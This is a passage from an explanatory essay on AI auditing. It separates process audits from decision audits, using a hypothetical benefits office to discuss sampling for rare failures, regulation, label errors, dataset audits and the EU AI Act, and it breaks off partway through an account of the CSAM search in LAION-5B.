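# Auditing how an AI system was built and auditing the decisions it makes

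## What the two kinds of audit examine

An AI audit is an independent, structured examination of an AI system, or of the organisation that builds or runs it, against a criterion set before the work begins. Employers, banks, hospitals and public agencies use such systems to make or guide decisions about people. A process audit examines how people made the system and how they run it: its data, design, testing and monitoring. A decision audit examines the system's outputs. It may look for patterns across thousands of them, or it may re-examine the facts behind a single decision, which makes it a case review.

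### Audits, tests and impact assessments

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines an audit as a systematic, independent process of gathering evidence and weighing it objectively to establish how far the subject meets the audit criteria (European Union Agency for Railways, *Audit*). Under ISO's *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), a criterion can be a statute, a published standard or a policy that the organisation wrote for itself. If that policy is lax, a clean result shows only that the organisation followed it. Without an agreed criterion, the auditor can offer little more than an informed opinion. As the UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) puts it, "without standards we have advice, not assurance". For auditors, assurance is the degree of confidence that an audit's conclusion justifies, given the access and evidence behind it.

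In *AI auditing*, Birhane, Steed and colleagues (2024) add two conditions for audits of AI. The audit must have an identified target, ideally a system in real use, and it must serve accountability, so that its findings can inform a judgement with consequences for the technology. They found 341 qualifying studies in the academic literature, excluding work on fairness or safety in the abstract and work on hypothetical models. Their test of independence is fairly mild, because auditors may work for the company that built the system as long as they are separate from the team that engineered it.

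These conditions help to distinguish an audit from related activities, though not sharply. The UK government's *Portfolio of AI assurance techniques* describes a performance test as measuring a system against quantitative requirements or benchmarks set beforehand. Such a test has a criterion of sorts, but it doesn't need an independent examiner, and developers routinely test their own work. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" more broadly, for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of an AI system or the organisation operating it, and "verification" for confirming that a specific claim is true. An audit can include both. On the paper's account, an audit differs in that a qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technology and claims to give other people grounds for relying on them.

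People who carry out an impact assessment mostly try to anticipate a system's wider effects on equality, human rights, the environment and so on. They may well do this before there is any conduct to examine. An auditor can later check whether the organisation carried out the assessment and acted on it.

### The process side and the decision side

An imaginary benefits office uses a model to approve or refuse 40,000 claims a year. The office trained the model on past files from the caseworkers who used to make these decisions.

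An auditor on the process side would probably start by checking whether those files cover the kinds of household that apply now, and whether the caseworkers decided them correctly or the model learned their mistakes. The auditor would then examine the design: what the office asked its developers to predict, which information they left out, how they tested the model and who accepted the results. Monitoring would come next. At each stage the auditor looks for controls, the steps an organisation takes to prevent or catch errors, such as a test before release or a second reader for refusals. A control can be documented but not followed, so auditors also check its operating effectiveness, meaning whether it worked over a period.

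An auditor of decisions starts from the 40,000 outcomes. To examine them in bulk, the auditor can compare approval rates between groups, for instance with the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. The auditor can also ask experienced caseworkers to decide a sample afresh and count the disagreements. In a case review, the auditor takes one refusal, collects the claimant's payslips and tenancy agreement, and applies the rules again. Case review works best where there is a ground truth, meaning a correct answer that somebody can know. There usually is one for income limits, but sometimes not for a rule that depends on whether two people live together as a couple.

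Monitoring is hard to classify because it is part of running the system but consists of looking at outputs. Suppose the office keeps a dashboard that counts refusals each week and sends an alert when the rate moves by more than five percentage points. Staff use it to watch for drift, a change over time in the claims that arrive, or in how the details of a claim relate to the right answer, that makes the model less accurate. An auditor who uses the log of decisions to work out whether the refusals were right is doing a decision audit. It is a process audit if the auditor asks whether the dashboard counts every claim, whether five points is a sensible threshold, and what staff did about an alert. It remains a process audit even if the auditor recounts the refusals from the same log to check the dashboard's arithmetic, because the kind of audit depends on what the conclusion is about, which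 here is the office's monitoring.

The same reasoning applies to tests before release. The developers' test produces outputs, but an auditor who examines whether the test was any good is examining the process. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) makes a similar distinction between "operational" audits, which cover data collection and logging, and "functional" audits, which check whether a system still performs as intended after deployment. Some familiar audits combine both kinds. The UK government, for example, describes a bias audit as covering both the input data and the resulting decisions.

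### Two lines of descent

*Auditing of AI* (Mökander, 2023), a review of the field, traces one kind of audit to financial and safety auditing and the other to experiments in the social sciences.

"Audit" comes from the Latin *auditus*, a hearing, and in Roman times it referred to official examinations of oral accounts. Medieval auditors checked the honesty of people who handled money. The modern financial audit dates from Britain's Joint Stock Companies Act of 1844, under which company directors had to give investors audited accounts. Shareholders needed a way to hold accountable the professional managers who ran large companies for them. For a long time auditors mainly checked past transactions against a fixed baseline. As risk-based auditing spread in the 1980s, they also began examining the organisation's processes to find weaknesses before they caused losses.

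Safety auditing grew out of the factories of nineteenth-century Britain, where workers formed unions and demanded better conditions. A safety auditor uses checklists and interviews to compare what a business does with its own policies and the law. A process audit of an AI system works in much the same way and has the same weakness, since the auditor depends on the organisation's cooperation to get evidence.

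Since the 1950s, social scientists have used "audit" in a different sense. Their audit study is a field experiment in which the researcher randomly varies a characteristic such as race or gender, sends people or applications into a real setting, and records how the treatment differs. The best-known version uses fictitious résumés that differ only in the applicant's name. The researcher needs no permission from the employer and learns nothing directly about the employer's procedures. Journalists and academics now apply the method to algorithms. In 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* set up 100 automated accounts to watch videos on TikTok and observed what the platform then recommended. *Auditing algorithms*, by the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, a body through which four UK regulators work together, includes this investigation among its examples.

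Drawing on the accounting scholar Michael Power, Mökander observes that commercial auditors work largely to provide reassurance, whereas researchers who run audit studies have often set out to expose an injustice and provoke a reaction. Both aims persist in AI auditing, and they partly explain why a company and its critics can each say they want audits but mean quite different things.

Mökander distinguishes between "narrow" and "broad" conceptions of AI auditing. The narrow conception focuses on the technology, and the auditor feeds a system different inputs and assesses the outputs. The broad conception focuses on process, and the auditor assesses whether the provider's quality management is adequate, meaning how it governs, tests and corrects its own work. Mökander regards the two as complementary and complains that the researchers who pursue them seldom talk to each other.

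Narrow and broad audits correspond fairly well, but not perfectly, to decision and process audits. Mökander also describes technology-oriented audits as concerned with a system's properties and capabilities, which would seem to include reading its source code. But reading the benefits model's code means examining its design, which is process work. Case review has little to do with experiments. Its precedent in this history, if it has one, is the older practice in financial auditing of taking one entry in the books and asking for the receipt.

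### Differences in terminology

Auditing has no generally accepted vocabulary. Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, finds that people often use auditing, impact assessment, evaluation and assurance interchangeably. In Bogen's example, some of those who call for audits want proof that a company has set up the risk management system that the EU AI Act requires, while others want measurements of unequal outcomes that someone could later challenge under civil rights law. The first group is asking for a process audit and the second for a decision audit, and a law that simply says "audit" may satisfy neither. According to the German Marshall Fund's *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability*, "audit" in a legal provision may mean anything from a self-assessment to a rigorous review by independent outsiders with access to the data.

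The most deliberate departure is *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026), which reserves "audit" for examining outcomes and uses "assurance" for examining process and outcomes together. Kim and colleagues take the contrast from business accounting, where they say an audit checks a company's statements and records, and assurance also covers the processes that produced them. They also think "audit" sounds retrospective and punitive, and want a word for constructive work that continues through a system's life. The accounting precedent seems weaker than they suggest, because Mökander reports that financial auditors have assessed organisational processes since the 1980s. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers use "audit" for examining either process or outcomes.

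The meaning of "assurance" also varies. The UK government uses the word for the whole activity of measuring, evaluating and communicating whether a system is trustworthy. Brundage and colleagues use it in a sense closer to a degree of confidence, and grade audits by four "AI Assurance Levels".

Even the terms "internal" and "external" are defined differently from one source to another. If the benefits office hires a consultancy to audit its model, Birhane and colleagues would call the consultancy an internal auditor because it has a contract with the office. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, call an audit internal if the organisation's own team does it and external if an independent firm does. Sources also disagree about whether a review of impact is an audit. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Examining the Black Box* (2020) treats "impact evaluation" as a form of impact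 assessment, separate from audit, whereas *Impact Matters!* (2026) uses Birhane and colleagues' definition to present an after-the-fact review of a project's effects as an audit. Readers therefore learn little from a statement that a system has been audited unless they also know what the auditor examined, against which criterion, and who paid.

### What different people ask of the benefits office

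The DRCF points out that managers want an audit to show whether a system suits its purpose, regulators want to know whether it complies with the law, and people affected by a decision may want the details behind it. In the benefits office example, these parties and a court might ask the following questions.

| Who asks | Question | What answers it |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant | Was my claim refused wrongly? | Case review |
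| Applicant | Does the model refuse people like me more often? | Decision audit in bulk |
| Manager | How many of this year's 40,000 decisions were wrong? | Decision audit in bulk |
| Manager | If the model got worse, would we notice? | Process audit of the monitoring |
| Regulator | Did the office test the model properly before using it? | Process audit of the design and testing |
| Regulator | Do approval rates differ between groups more than the law allows? | Decision audit in bulk |
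| Court | Was this particular refusal lawful? | Case review |
| Court | Did the office take reasonable care in adopting and running the model? | Process audit |

The table is a simplification. A court that hears a discrimination claim will want the bulk figures too, and an applicant whose case review finds a wrong income record may reasonably ask how the record got there, which is a question about process. Regulators also differ in what they examine. According to the DRCF, the UK's financial regulator may concentrate on governance and accountability, while its data protection regulator may look at both how personal data is processed and the outcomes.

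Who would do the auditing depends on where the office is. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) suggests several bodies that could audit a US federal agency, including a unit inside the agency, the Government Accountability Office (which already evaluates agencies' technology programmes) and the inspectors general, who can investigate failures. In the European Union, Verma and colleagues list social welfare systems among those the AI Act treats as high-risk. The Act requires technical documentation and logs for high-risk systems.

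Those records matter to every row of the table. Verma and colleagues use "auditability" for the features of a system and its surroundings that make an audit possible, including access to data and a traceable path from data to decision. Suppose the benefits office overwrites each claimant's income figure every month and keeps no copy of the data the model used for each decision. A reviewer with the payslips could still establish whether a claimant qualified, but nobody could reconstruct why the model rejected the claim.

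## Why the two are examined separately

The argument for examining the two separately has three premises. A system can make right or wrong decisions whether it was built carefully or carelessly. A sample of decisions cannot rule out rare failures, even if every decision in it is correct. The two audits also happen at different times, require different evidence and skills, and lead to different remedies. If these premises are right, neither audit can replace the other, though this doesn't mean that different people must carry them out.

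### Good processes and wrong decisions

Suppose the benefits office tested the model on recent claims from every kind of household, and a second reader checks each refusal. The model refuses a claim from someone who earns more than the income limit, and the payslips confirm the figure. Neither an audit of how the system was built nor an audit of its decisions would find anything wrong.

An employer might report one worker's wages under another worker's name. When the second worker applies for benefits, the model refuses the claim, and a reviewer who sees the same false figure agrees. Somebody who qualifies gets nothing, even though the office may have done everything that anyone could reasonably ask of it. Wrong decisions needn't come from unusual mistakes. If the office adopted a model that gets 98 per cent of claims right, perhaps because its caseworkers did no better, it accepted about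 800 wrong decisions a year among its 40,000.

Now suppose the office was careless and never tested the model on self-employed people, who were scarce in the training files. The model learned to treat a business's takings as its owner's income. It correctly refuses a plumber whose profits are far above the limit, and a case review would confirm that decision without uncovering the flaw. It also refuses a childminder whose takings exceed the limit but whose profits do not, so both the process and the decision are bad. A case review would get the childminder paid, but somebody has to look at the testing to learn that every self-employed claimant is at risk.

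A usable standard for judging a process has to be based on what people could reasonably have known and done at the time. If a wrong decision meant that the process behind it was never sound, nobody could judge a process until all its decisions had been made, and the office could never approve a model before using it.

A better objection is that luck evens out. Over 40,000 claims, a careless office will probably make more mistakes than a careful one, so a large enough decision audit would expose it and make the process audit redundant. I think this is mostly right for common errors. If one applicant in ten is self-employed, a sample of several hundred claims should reveal the problem with business income. The reply to this objection depends on rare errors.

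### How many clean cases rule out a rare failure

Let p be the chance that any one decision is a serious failure, and suppose that failures occur independently. A randomly chosen case is clean with probability 1 − p, and n such cases are all clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of seeing at least one failure is therefore 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. An auditor who wants confidence C that the failure rate is below p needs a sample large enough that a system failing at rate p would have shown at least one failure with probability C or more:

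1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≥ C

This rearranges to (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − C. Taking logarithms, and reversing the inequality because ln(1 − p) is negative, gives the smallest sufficient sample, rounded up to a whole case:

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p)

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean cases needed at 95% confidence | Clean cases needed at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
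| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

At 95 per cent confidence, the required sample size is close to three divided by p, the highest failure rate the standard allows. Every case in the sample has to be clean, so even a system that meets the standard can fail the test. A system that fails once in 200 cases has half the failure rate that a 1-in-100 standard allows, but a sample of 299 would still include at least one failure nearly four times out of five. To allow for a single failure, an auditor needs 473 cases.

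In the benefits office, a rate of 1 in 10,000 means four claims a year. That might be tolerable if the errors are small underpayments, but not if they cut off a family's whole income. If a caseworker needs an hour to decide a claim afresh, checking 30,000 claims would take one person about eighteen years. An auditor concerned only with the 40,000 decisions already on file, and not with the model's future behaviour, could check about 21,000, because each check leaves fewer decisions that might contain the errors. The formula also assumes that the sample resembles future claims, which drift would undermine, and that the checker always recognises a wrong answer.

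Engineers met this problem decades ago in aircraft. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a control system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testers running a single copy would expect to wait more than 1.1 million years for the first failure, and testers running 10,000 copies at once would expect to wait 114 years. Fixing each fault as it appears and extrapolating from the improvement doesn't help much. For one experimental program, Butler and Finelli calculated that testers would need about 340,000 years to find the last fault they had to remove.

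Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached much the same conclusion using Bayesian statistics, in which evidence revises an observer's prior belief. An observer who starts with no opinion about a program and watches it run for 1,000 hours without failing can give only even odds that it will run for another 1,000 without failing. To give even odds on a billion hours, the observer would have to watch for a billion hours or be nearly convinced from the start. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related systems, recommends statistical testing but recognises that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate that way.

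Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but can be tested quickly. If the control system received one input a month, and each test took a tenth of a second, the million-year wait would fall to 16 days. A benefits model looks like such a system, since an auditor could run it on a million invented claims overnight. But the auditor would also need to know the correct decision for each claim. A second program could do the arithmetic for the income limit, so output testing might rule out rare failures of that rule, but no program could determine which claimants live together as a couple.

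Littlewood and Strigini also question whether process evidence can fill the gap. If a development method has succeeded in all n of its previous uses, and the observer began with no view of its merits, the expected chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, that chance is 11/12, which leaves a one in twelve chance that the next product falls short. Even 11/12 is probably too high, because the new product may differ from the old ones in ways that matter. Adding a long failure-free test to a good track record raises confidence, but not dramatically.

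I don't think this defeats the case for process audits, though it limits what they can guarantee. The calculation uses only a process's track record, but an auditor can also inspect how the process works. Someone who reads the code that handles claimants with two tenancies may see that it fails, without waiting for such a claimant to apply. This finds particular faults but doesn't show how many others remain.

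The other option, which Littlewood and Strigini discuss, is to set up the wider system so that the software doesn't need to be so reliable. Under guidelines for the UK nuclear industry, assessors were never to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, which pushes designers towards separate backup mechanisms. The benefits office could do something similar by requiring a caseworker to telephone the claimant before any payment stops. A process audit would then check whether staff make those calls, which is a question of operating effectiveness.

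### Timing, access, skills and remedies

A process audit can take place before a system has made any decisions. In 2018 a self-driving car killed a woman who was crossing an Arizona road at night. Its software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but could not determine whether she was a cyclist, a pedestrian or something else. Coglianese and Crum (2025) speculate in *Leashes, not guardrails* that an outside review of the company's safety plan might have led to more night-time testing and averted the crash. An audit of outcomes could only have recorded her death after it happened.

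The two audits also require different evidence and skills. A process auditor needs test records, staff to interview and often the code, all of which the office controls, along with skills in software testing and data management. An auditor who compares groups in bulk needs the decision log, some way of knowing who belongs to which group, and training in statistics. A case reviewer needs knowledge of benefits law and documents that the claimant may hold and the office may never have seen.

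The office can correct the refusal of the childminder's claim by paying it with arrears, and can correct the process by adding self-employed claims to the training data, retraining the model and testing it again. Doing only one of these would leave either the model unchanged or the childminder unpaid.

The two kinds of audit also differ in cost. A reviewer who re-decides claims has to do roughly the same work for each one, but examining the testing costs about the same whether the model decides 4,000 claims or 400,000. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* uses this point to support its proposal that US courts defer to agencies that have properly audited their AI. It argues that one evaluation of the system can often serve many decisions, so the cost of oversight grows more slowly than the number of decisions. The saving lasts only while the office keeps using the system that the auditor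 examined, so the article also proposes a rule for identifying when an update changes a model so much that the agency must go through a fresh procedure.

These seem to be matters of convenience, and one team with an engineer, a statistician and a lawyer could probably do the whole job. Kim and colleagues designed their framework for such a combined examination, in which assessors interview the people involved at each stage and also analyse data, models and experimental results. The conclusions, however, need to stay separate. If the team gave the office a single grade, averaging an excellent testing programme with a run of wrong refusals, neither the manager nor the claimants would learn what they needed to know.

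### Regulating management or results

Regulators faced a similar choice long before they turned to AI. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts rules by the stage of a firm's work at which they apply. Technology-based rules prescribe equipment or methods. Performance-based rules set a result and let the firm decide how to reach it. Management-based rules require the firm to study its hazards and plan how to control them, and sometimes to follow the plan.

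In their analysis, performance rules work well when the government can measure results cheaply. Prescribing a technology works when firms are similar and their methods change slowly. The case for management-based regulation is strongest when neither condition holds.

Food safety shows how the two approaches can fit together. American inspectors used to examine carcasses by sight and smell, a method known as "poke and sniff", which is little use for detecting microbes. In 1996 the US Department of Agriculture required meat and poultry firms to adopt Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP). A firm must identify what could go wrong at each stage, pick the points where it can control the hazard, set a limit for each point, monitor it, and record what it did when a limit wasn't met. The department also tests for *E. coli* and *Salmonella* to see whether the process is working. It can't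 rely on those tests alone, because inspectors can take only a limited number of samples and some meat has to leave the plant before the laboratory reports. This is close to the rare-failure problem, in that the regulator examines the process because it can't test enough of the product.

Coglianese and Crum extend the argument to AI, which they consider too varied and too changeable for fixed designs or uniform tests. They propose that firms identify possible harms, test for them and keep monitoring, and that regulators or outside auditors be able to check the plans and procedures. They see this approach in the EU AI Act, which requires continuous risk management throughout a high-risk system's life. They make an exception for narrow, well-defined uses such as an AI-assisted car brake, which can reasonably face the same test as any other brake.

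By that reasoning, the benefits model is more like the brake than a general-purpose chatbot. It has one task and written rules, and many claims have a correct answer. A regulator could sensibly set a maximum error rate for decisions about income. The regulator would have to rely more on the office's testing and supervision for rules that require judgement and for rare failures.

### Process and outcome accountability in experiments

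Psychologists have studied the same distinction in individuals. Under process accountability, people expect to justify how they reached a judgement, and under outcome accountability they expect others to judge them by the result. In *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, Lerner and Tetlock (1999) reviewed a large literature on both. One of their main questions was when accountability reduces bias, when it makes no difference and when it makes bias worse. Some kinds of accountability may therefore not improve judgement.

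Much of the experimental work emphasised the benefits of process accountability. In *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, Patil, Vieider and Tetlock reviewed that work and identified what it had overlooked, especially the relational side of accountability. In later experiments, process accountability, outcome accountability and mixtures of the two each had advantages and drawbacks, depending on the task.

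This modestly supports keeping the two judgements apart. Managers who assessed the benefits office's developers only by individual results would blame them for the employer's false wage report and credit them with the plumber's correct refusal. But the experiments were about people. A model won't take more care because an auditor is coming, so any such benefit has to come through the developers, second readers and managers around it.

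### Faults between two auditors

Separate audits can miss a fault that lies between the parts they cover. Suppose the housing database stores weekly rent but the model reads the figure as monthly. The process auditor, whose brief covers the model, finds sound training data and careful tests, because the test files happened to use the right units. The decision auditor applies the rules to the logged inputs and finds that the model gave the correct answer for each one. Neither auditor had to examine the link between the database and the model, so both report no problems, and the office refuses help to people whose rent looks like a quarter of what they pay.

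Faults like this are probably not unusual. Mökander takes from safety auditing the lesson that most accidents with engineered systems come from flawed requirements or handling errors rather than the failure of a technical component. The German Marshall Fund similarly warns that an audit's findings depend on which parts of a larger system the auditor examines, including its staff and their incentives. An auditor who examines parts in isolation can draw the wrong conclusion about the whole system.

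I think the criticism is a good one against separate audits that never exchange evidence, but less convincing against separate conclusions. In the rent example, a case reviewer who starts from the tenancy agreement would find the error, and a process auditor who hears about it could trace the figure back to the database and ask how many other claims it affected. Hiring two consultancies under separate contracts doesn't ensure that this happens, so the office has to make somebody responsible for the connections between systems and for passing findings from one auditor to the other.

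### The unproven link from process to outcome

Researchers have not shown that better processes cause better outcomes in AI, as Kim and colleagues acknowledge. Their framework relies on the "widely accepted premise" that design and governance shape how a system behaves, and they say that a rigorous test would require long-running studies across several fields. In their view, process and outcomes are each an incomplete signal of quality.

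Evidence from other fields is somewhat encouraging. Coglianese and Crum cite research that found lower toxic air pollution in US states that required firms to plan for prevention, and fewer foodborne illnesses after the HACCP rules took effect. They add that good results are "never guaranteed". The research also concerns laws that require firms to plan, so it does not show that an auditor's favourable opinion of a plan predicts good results.

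Aviation regulators have faced the same gap. Littlewood and Strigini quote a standard for aircraft software whose drafters looked for a way to estimate the probability of errors remaining after verification, but found none they could trust. The standard calls for good practice and documentation instead. Littlewood and Strigini object that, as they read it, the standard requires a very low failure probability and then accepts "some other, insufficient method of certification".

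The weaker the link between process and outcome, the less a process audit can prove about a system's decisions, and the more reason there is to check those decisions directly. Researchers would also need separate records to measure the link. If auditors graded the testing in 50 benefits offices and independently measured their error rates, researchers could compare the two. They could not do so if each office had only a combined score.

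### Auditing as ritual

The idea that commercial auditors work mainly to reassure comes from Michael Power's *The Audit Society* (1997), which calls financial auditing a "ritual of verification". Mökander views this ritual fairly generously, because regular and transparent procedures can help parties with competing interests trust one another. But Mökander also reports a warning from safety auditing that box-ticking can make accidents more likely by giving people a false sense of security.

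Process audits seem especially prone to the problem, because the organisation produces most of the evidence. Coglianese and Lazer note that firms may treat planning as a paper exercise and write whichever plan is cheapest to carry out. A Massachusetts law required firms to write plans for reducing their use of toxic chemicals but did not require them to follow the plans. Outside auditors don't necessarily solve this, because a certifier that the firm chooses and pays has a reason to be slightly lenient.

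Google's privacy assessment is an example of the comfort an audit can give. The US Federal Trade Commission often settles privacy cases by requiring companies to get outside assessments of their privacy programmes. According to the German Marshall Fund, Google submitted one that suggested perfect compliance, even though courts ruled against it in several cases during the same period, some of which suggested that it had broken federal wiretapping law. The assessors measured the programme against Google's own goals.

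Procedure can also accumulate until it obstructs the scrutiny it was meant to provide. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* argues that US courts, unable to judge technical decisions on their merits, came to rely on procedure as a proxy. A recent revision of the national limit on fine-particle air pollution changed only one number, but it took three years, drew 700,000 comments and came with a 200-page preamble.

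A decision audit offers some protection against auditing becoming a ritual. However complete the benefits office's files are, an auditor can still check whether a claimant's payslips support the refusal. The protection is incomplete, because an office could calculate the same impact ratio every year for the same few groups and check nothing else. Even a frank audit can change little if nobody has to act on it. Facebook commissioned a civil rights audit in 2018, and the auditors' 89-page report in 2020 sharply criticised its decisions on hate speech and election misinformation. The company promised to adopt more of the auditors' proposals but said it would not make every change they had called for.

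## Auditing the data

A data audit is the part of a process audit that examines the records developers use to build and test a system. In the benefits office, these are the caseworkers' old files, say 200,000. The auditor wants to know where the files came from, whether the office is allowed to use them, who is missing from them, how many contain the wrong answer, and whether the developers kept the test files separate from the training files.

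### Origin, legal basis and coverage

The office first gives the auditor an inventory of its datasets, their versions, and the contracts or permissions under which it obtained them. *Checklist for AI Auditing*, which Galdon Clavell wrote for the European Data Protection Board, provides a form for recording whether documents such as data-sharing agreements and permissions to reuse data exist. The office has to justify any that are missing. The auditor then traces some records back to their source. If 30,000 of the files have reference numbers in a format the office never used, they may turn out to come from a neighbouring office that applied a more generous housing rule. The auditor would then conclude that the inventory is wrong and that 15 per cent of the training data reflects the other office's policy.

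Even when the auditor knows where the files came from, the office may not have the right to use them. A claimant who sent in payslips to get help with the rent did not necessarily agree to their use in training a model. For each dataset, the auditor asks which legal ground the office relies on, and even accurate data can fail this check. Galdon Clavell wants a separate answer for each stage, because developers may need information for testing that they don't need for training. For example, the office may want to keep ethnicity out of the model but can't easily check for unequal treatment without it. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a 2026 European Union law known as the Digital Omnibus extended the legal basis for some processing of personal data to detect bias.

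To judge coverage, the auditor needs a description of the people the system will assess from a source other than the training files, such as last year's applications. Galdon Clavell's checklist covers how often each characteristic appears and how characteristics combine. For example, self-employed people might be 10 per cent of applicants but only 2 per cent of the training files. That might still be 4,000 files, but only 40 of them might come from people who also receive a disability payment. The auditor can report that gap as a fact, but can't conclude from it that the model handles such people badly, since their claims may follow the same pattern as everyone else's.

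### Errors in the labels

A label is the answer attached to a record, which here is the caseworker's decision to approve or refuse a claim. Whether that decision was the right thing to predict is a question about design. To check the labels, the auditor takes a sample of files and decides each claim again from the original documents, preferably without seeing the caseworker's decision. This is slow, so it helps to know which files to check first.

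Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for wrong labels in ten test sets commonly used to compare models on images, text and sound. A model predicted the label of each record without having trained on that record. A method called confident learning used these predictions to estimate how often the people who labelled the data had confused one category with another, such as tigers with cheetahs. It then flagged about as many records as the estimate implied were mislabelled, starting with those where the model's predictions most strongly favoured a different label. Five crowdworkers checked each flagged record, or each of a sample of them in the two largest datasets. The researchers counted a label as wrong if fewer than three workers agreed with it.

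On average the workers confirmed 51 per cent of the flags, which implied an error rate of at least 3.3 per cent across the ten test sets. The rate ranged from 0.15 per cent for a set of handwritten digits to about 10 per cent for a set of quick sketches. In ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the workers confirmed 2,916 errors among 50,000 images, or about 6 per cent. Only about half of those had a clear alternative label. In the rest, the workers saw both objects, saw neither or couldn't agree, so some of the "errors" are images with no single correct label.

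Northcutt and colleagues also checked what their method had missed. Experts examined 1,000 ImageNet photographs that it had not flagged and found a problem with 16 per cent of them. Flagged images were 2.6 times as likely to be wrong, but there were so many more unflagged images that they contained most of the errors. The true error rate was probably closer to 20 per cent. An auditor who reports only the confirmed flags will therefore understate the problem, perhaps by a lot, and should always sample the unflagged data too.

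Correcting the labels hardly changed the overall ranking of 34 models, but it almost reversed their ranking on the mislabelled images alone. On those images, NASNet, a large model, fell from first to 29th when the researchers used the corrected labels, while the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first. The larger models had apparently learned to reproduce the labellers' systematic mistakes. If caseworkers at the benefits office wrongly counted a business's takings as income, a model that copies the mistake will likewise score better on their files than a model that applies the law.

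Northcutt and colleagues published their code and corrected test sets, and warned that some of the corrections were doubtful. The models they ranked are long out of date, but an auditor could still use their procedure on the benefits files.

### Overlap and documentation

A test is informative only if the model hasn't already seen the answers. The developers give the auditor both the training set and the test set, and the auditor looks for records that appear in each. Exact copies are easy to find with a hash, a short code computed from a record that is always the same for identical records. Near-copies are harder to find. A household might apply in March and again in September with the same rent and wages, and if the developers split the files at random, one application may land in the training set and the other in the test set. The auditor can group files by household, remove the overlap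 and run the test again. If accuracy drops from 98 per cent to 93 per cent, the first figure was partly due to memorisation. Even well-known datasets can contain duplicates. Northcutt and colleagues found duplicate images in Caltech-256, one of the ten datasets they studied, and could find no earlier mention of them.

The last item is the datasheet, which documents why people made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected, labelled and cleaned it, and which uses it suits. The idea comes from electronics, where manufacturers supply a datasheet with each component. An auditor should check the datasheet's claims. If the benefits datasheet records that two caseworkers decided every file independently, the auditor asks to see the second decisions. In *Auditing AI*, Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues suggest requiring developers to disclose and justify how they acquired and cleaned their data.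 They prefer this to strict numerical thresholds, which developers can usually get around. A missing datasheet doesn't prove that the data are bad, but it may leave the auditor unable to say much about where they came from.

### Article 10 as a criterion

Article 10 of the EU AI Act gives a criterion for judging these findings for high-risk systems, which include many used in social welfare. According to *Article 10 data and data governance*, developers need suitable practices for design choices, data collection and origin (including the original purpose of collecting personal data), labelling, cleaning, and stating what the data are supposed to measure. They must also assess whether they have enough suitable data. The copy published by DATUREX, a German data protection consultancy, also lists duties to look for biases that could harm people's health, safety or rights, to take measures against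 them, and to identify gaps in the data and ways to fill them.

The article's third paragraph requires the data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, "to the best extent possible", complete and free of errors. The summary on the European Commission's *Article 10* page omits that qualification and requires data that are free of errors, a standard that none of Northcutt's ten datasets would meet. The Act's recital 67, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 67*, clarifies that the standard also covers labels.

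An auditor who finds that 3 per cent of the benefits labels are wrong therefore can't declare a breach on that figure alone. The auditor must also consider which claimants the errors affect and what the office could reasonably have done to find them. "Sufficiently representative" requires similar judgement because the Act sets no numerical threshold for it. Technical standards should eventually make this easier, and the rules were delayed partly so that the standards could be ready first. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products. Until then, the benefits office could adopt Article 10 voluntarily, well before it faces the Act's formal conformity assessment.

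### Searching for rare bad records

Take a dataset of a billion records, 1,000 of which nobody should use for training. Each random draw has a one-in-a-million chance of hitting a bad record, so a sample of 100,000 contains 0.1 of them on average. The rare-failure formula gives the chance of finding at least one:

1 − (1 − 0.000001)¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095

That is about 10 per cent. The auditor would need to examine about three million records to have a 95 per cent chance of finding a bad one.

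A targeted search does better when the bad records share a feature that the auditor can easily search for. For example, a filter might pick out ten million records, including 800 of the 1,000 bad ones. The rate in that group is 1 in 12,500, so a random sample of 100,000 from it would contain eight bad records on average, and the chance of finding at least one rises above 99.9 per cent. However, this sample doesn't directly estimate the rate in the whole dataset. If the search finds nothing, the filter may have selected for the wrong feature.

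The non-profit organisation LAION built LAION-5B from the public web as a list of 5.8 billion links to images, with captions. Developers used parts of it to train the image generator Stable Diffusion. Thiel (2023) searched the dataset for child sexual abuse material (CSAM) on behalf of the Stanford Internet Observatory and reported the work in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*. In an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, Thiel recalled that an outside party had warned about the dataset, but that a first sample of suspect links produced no matches.

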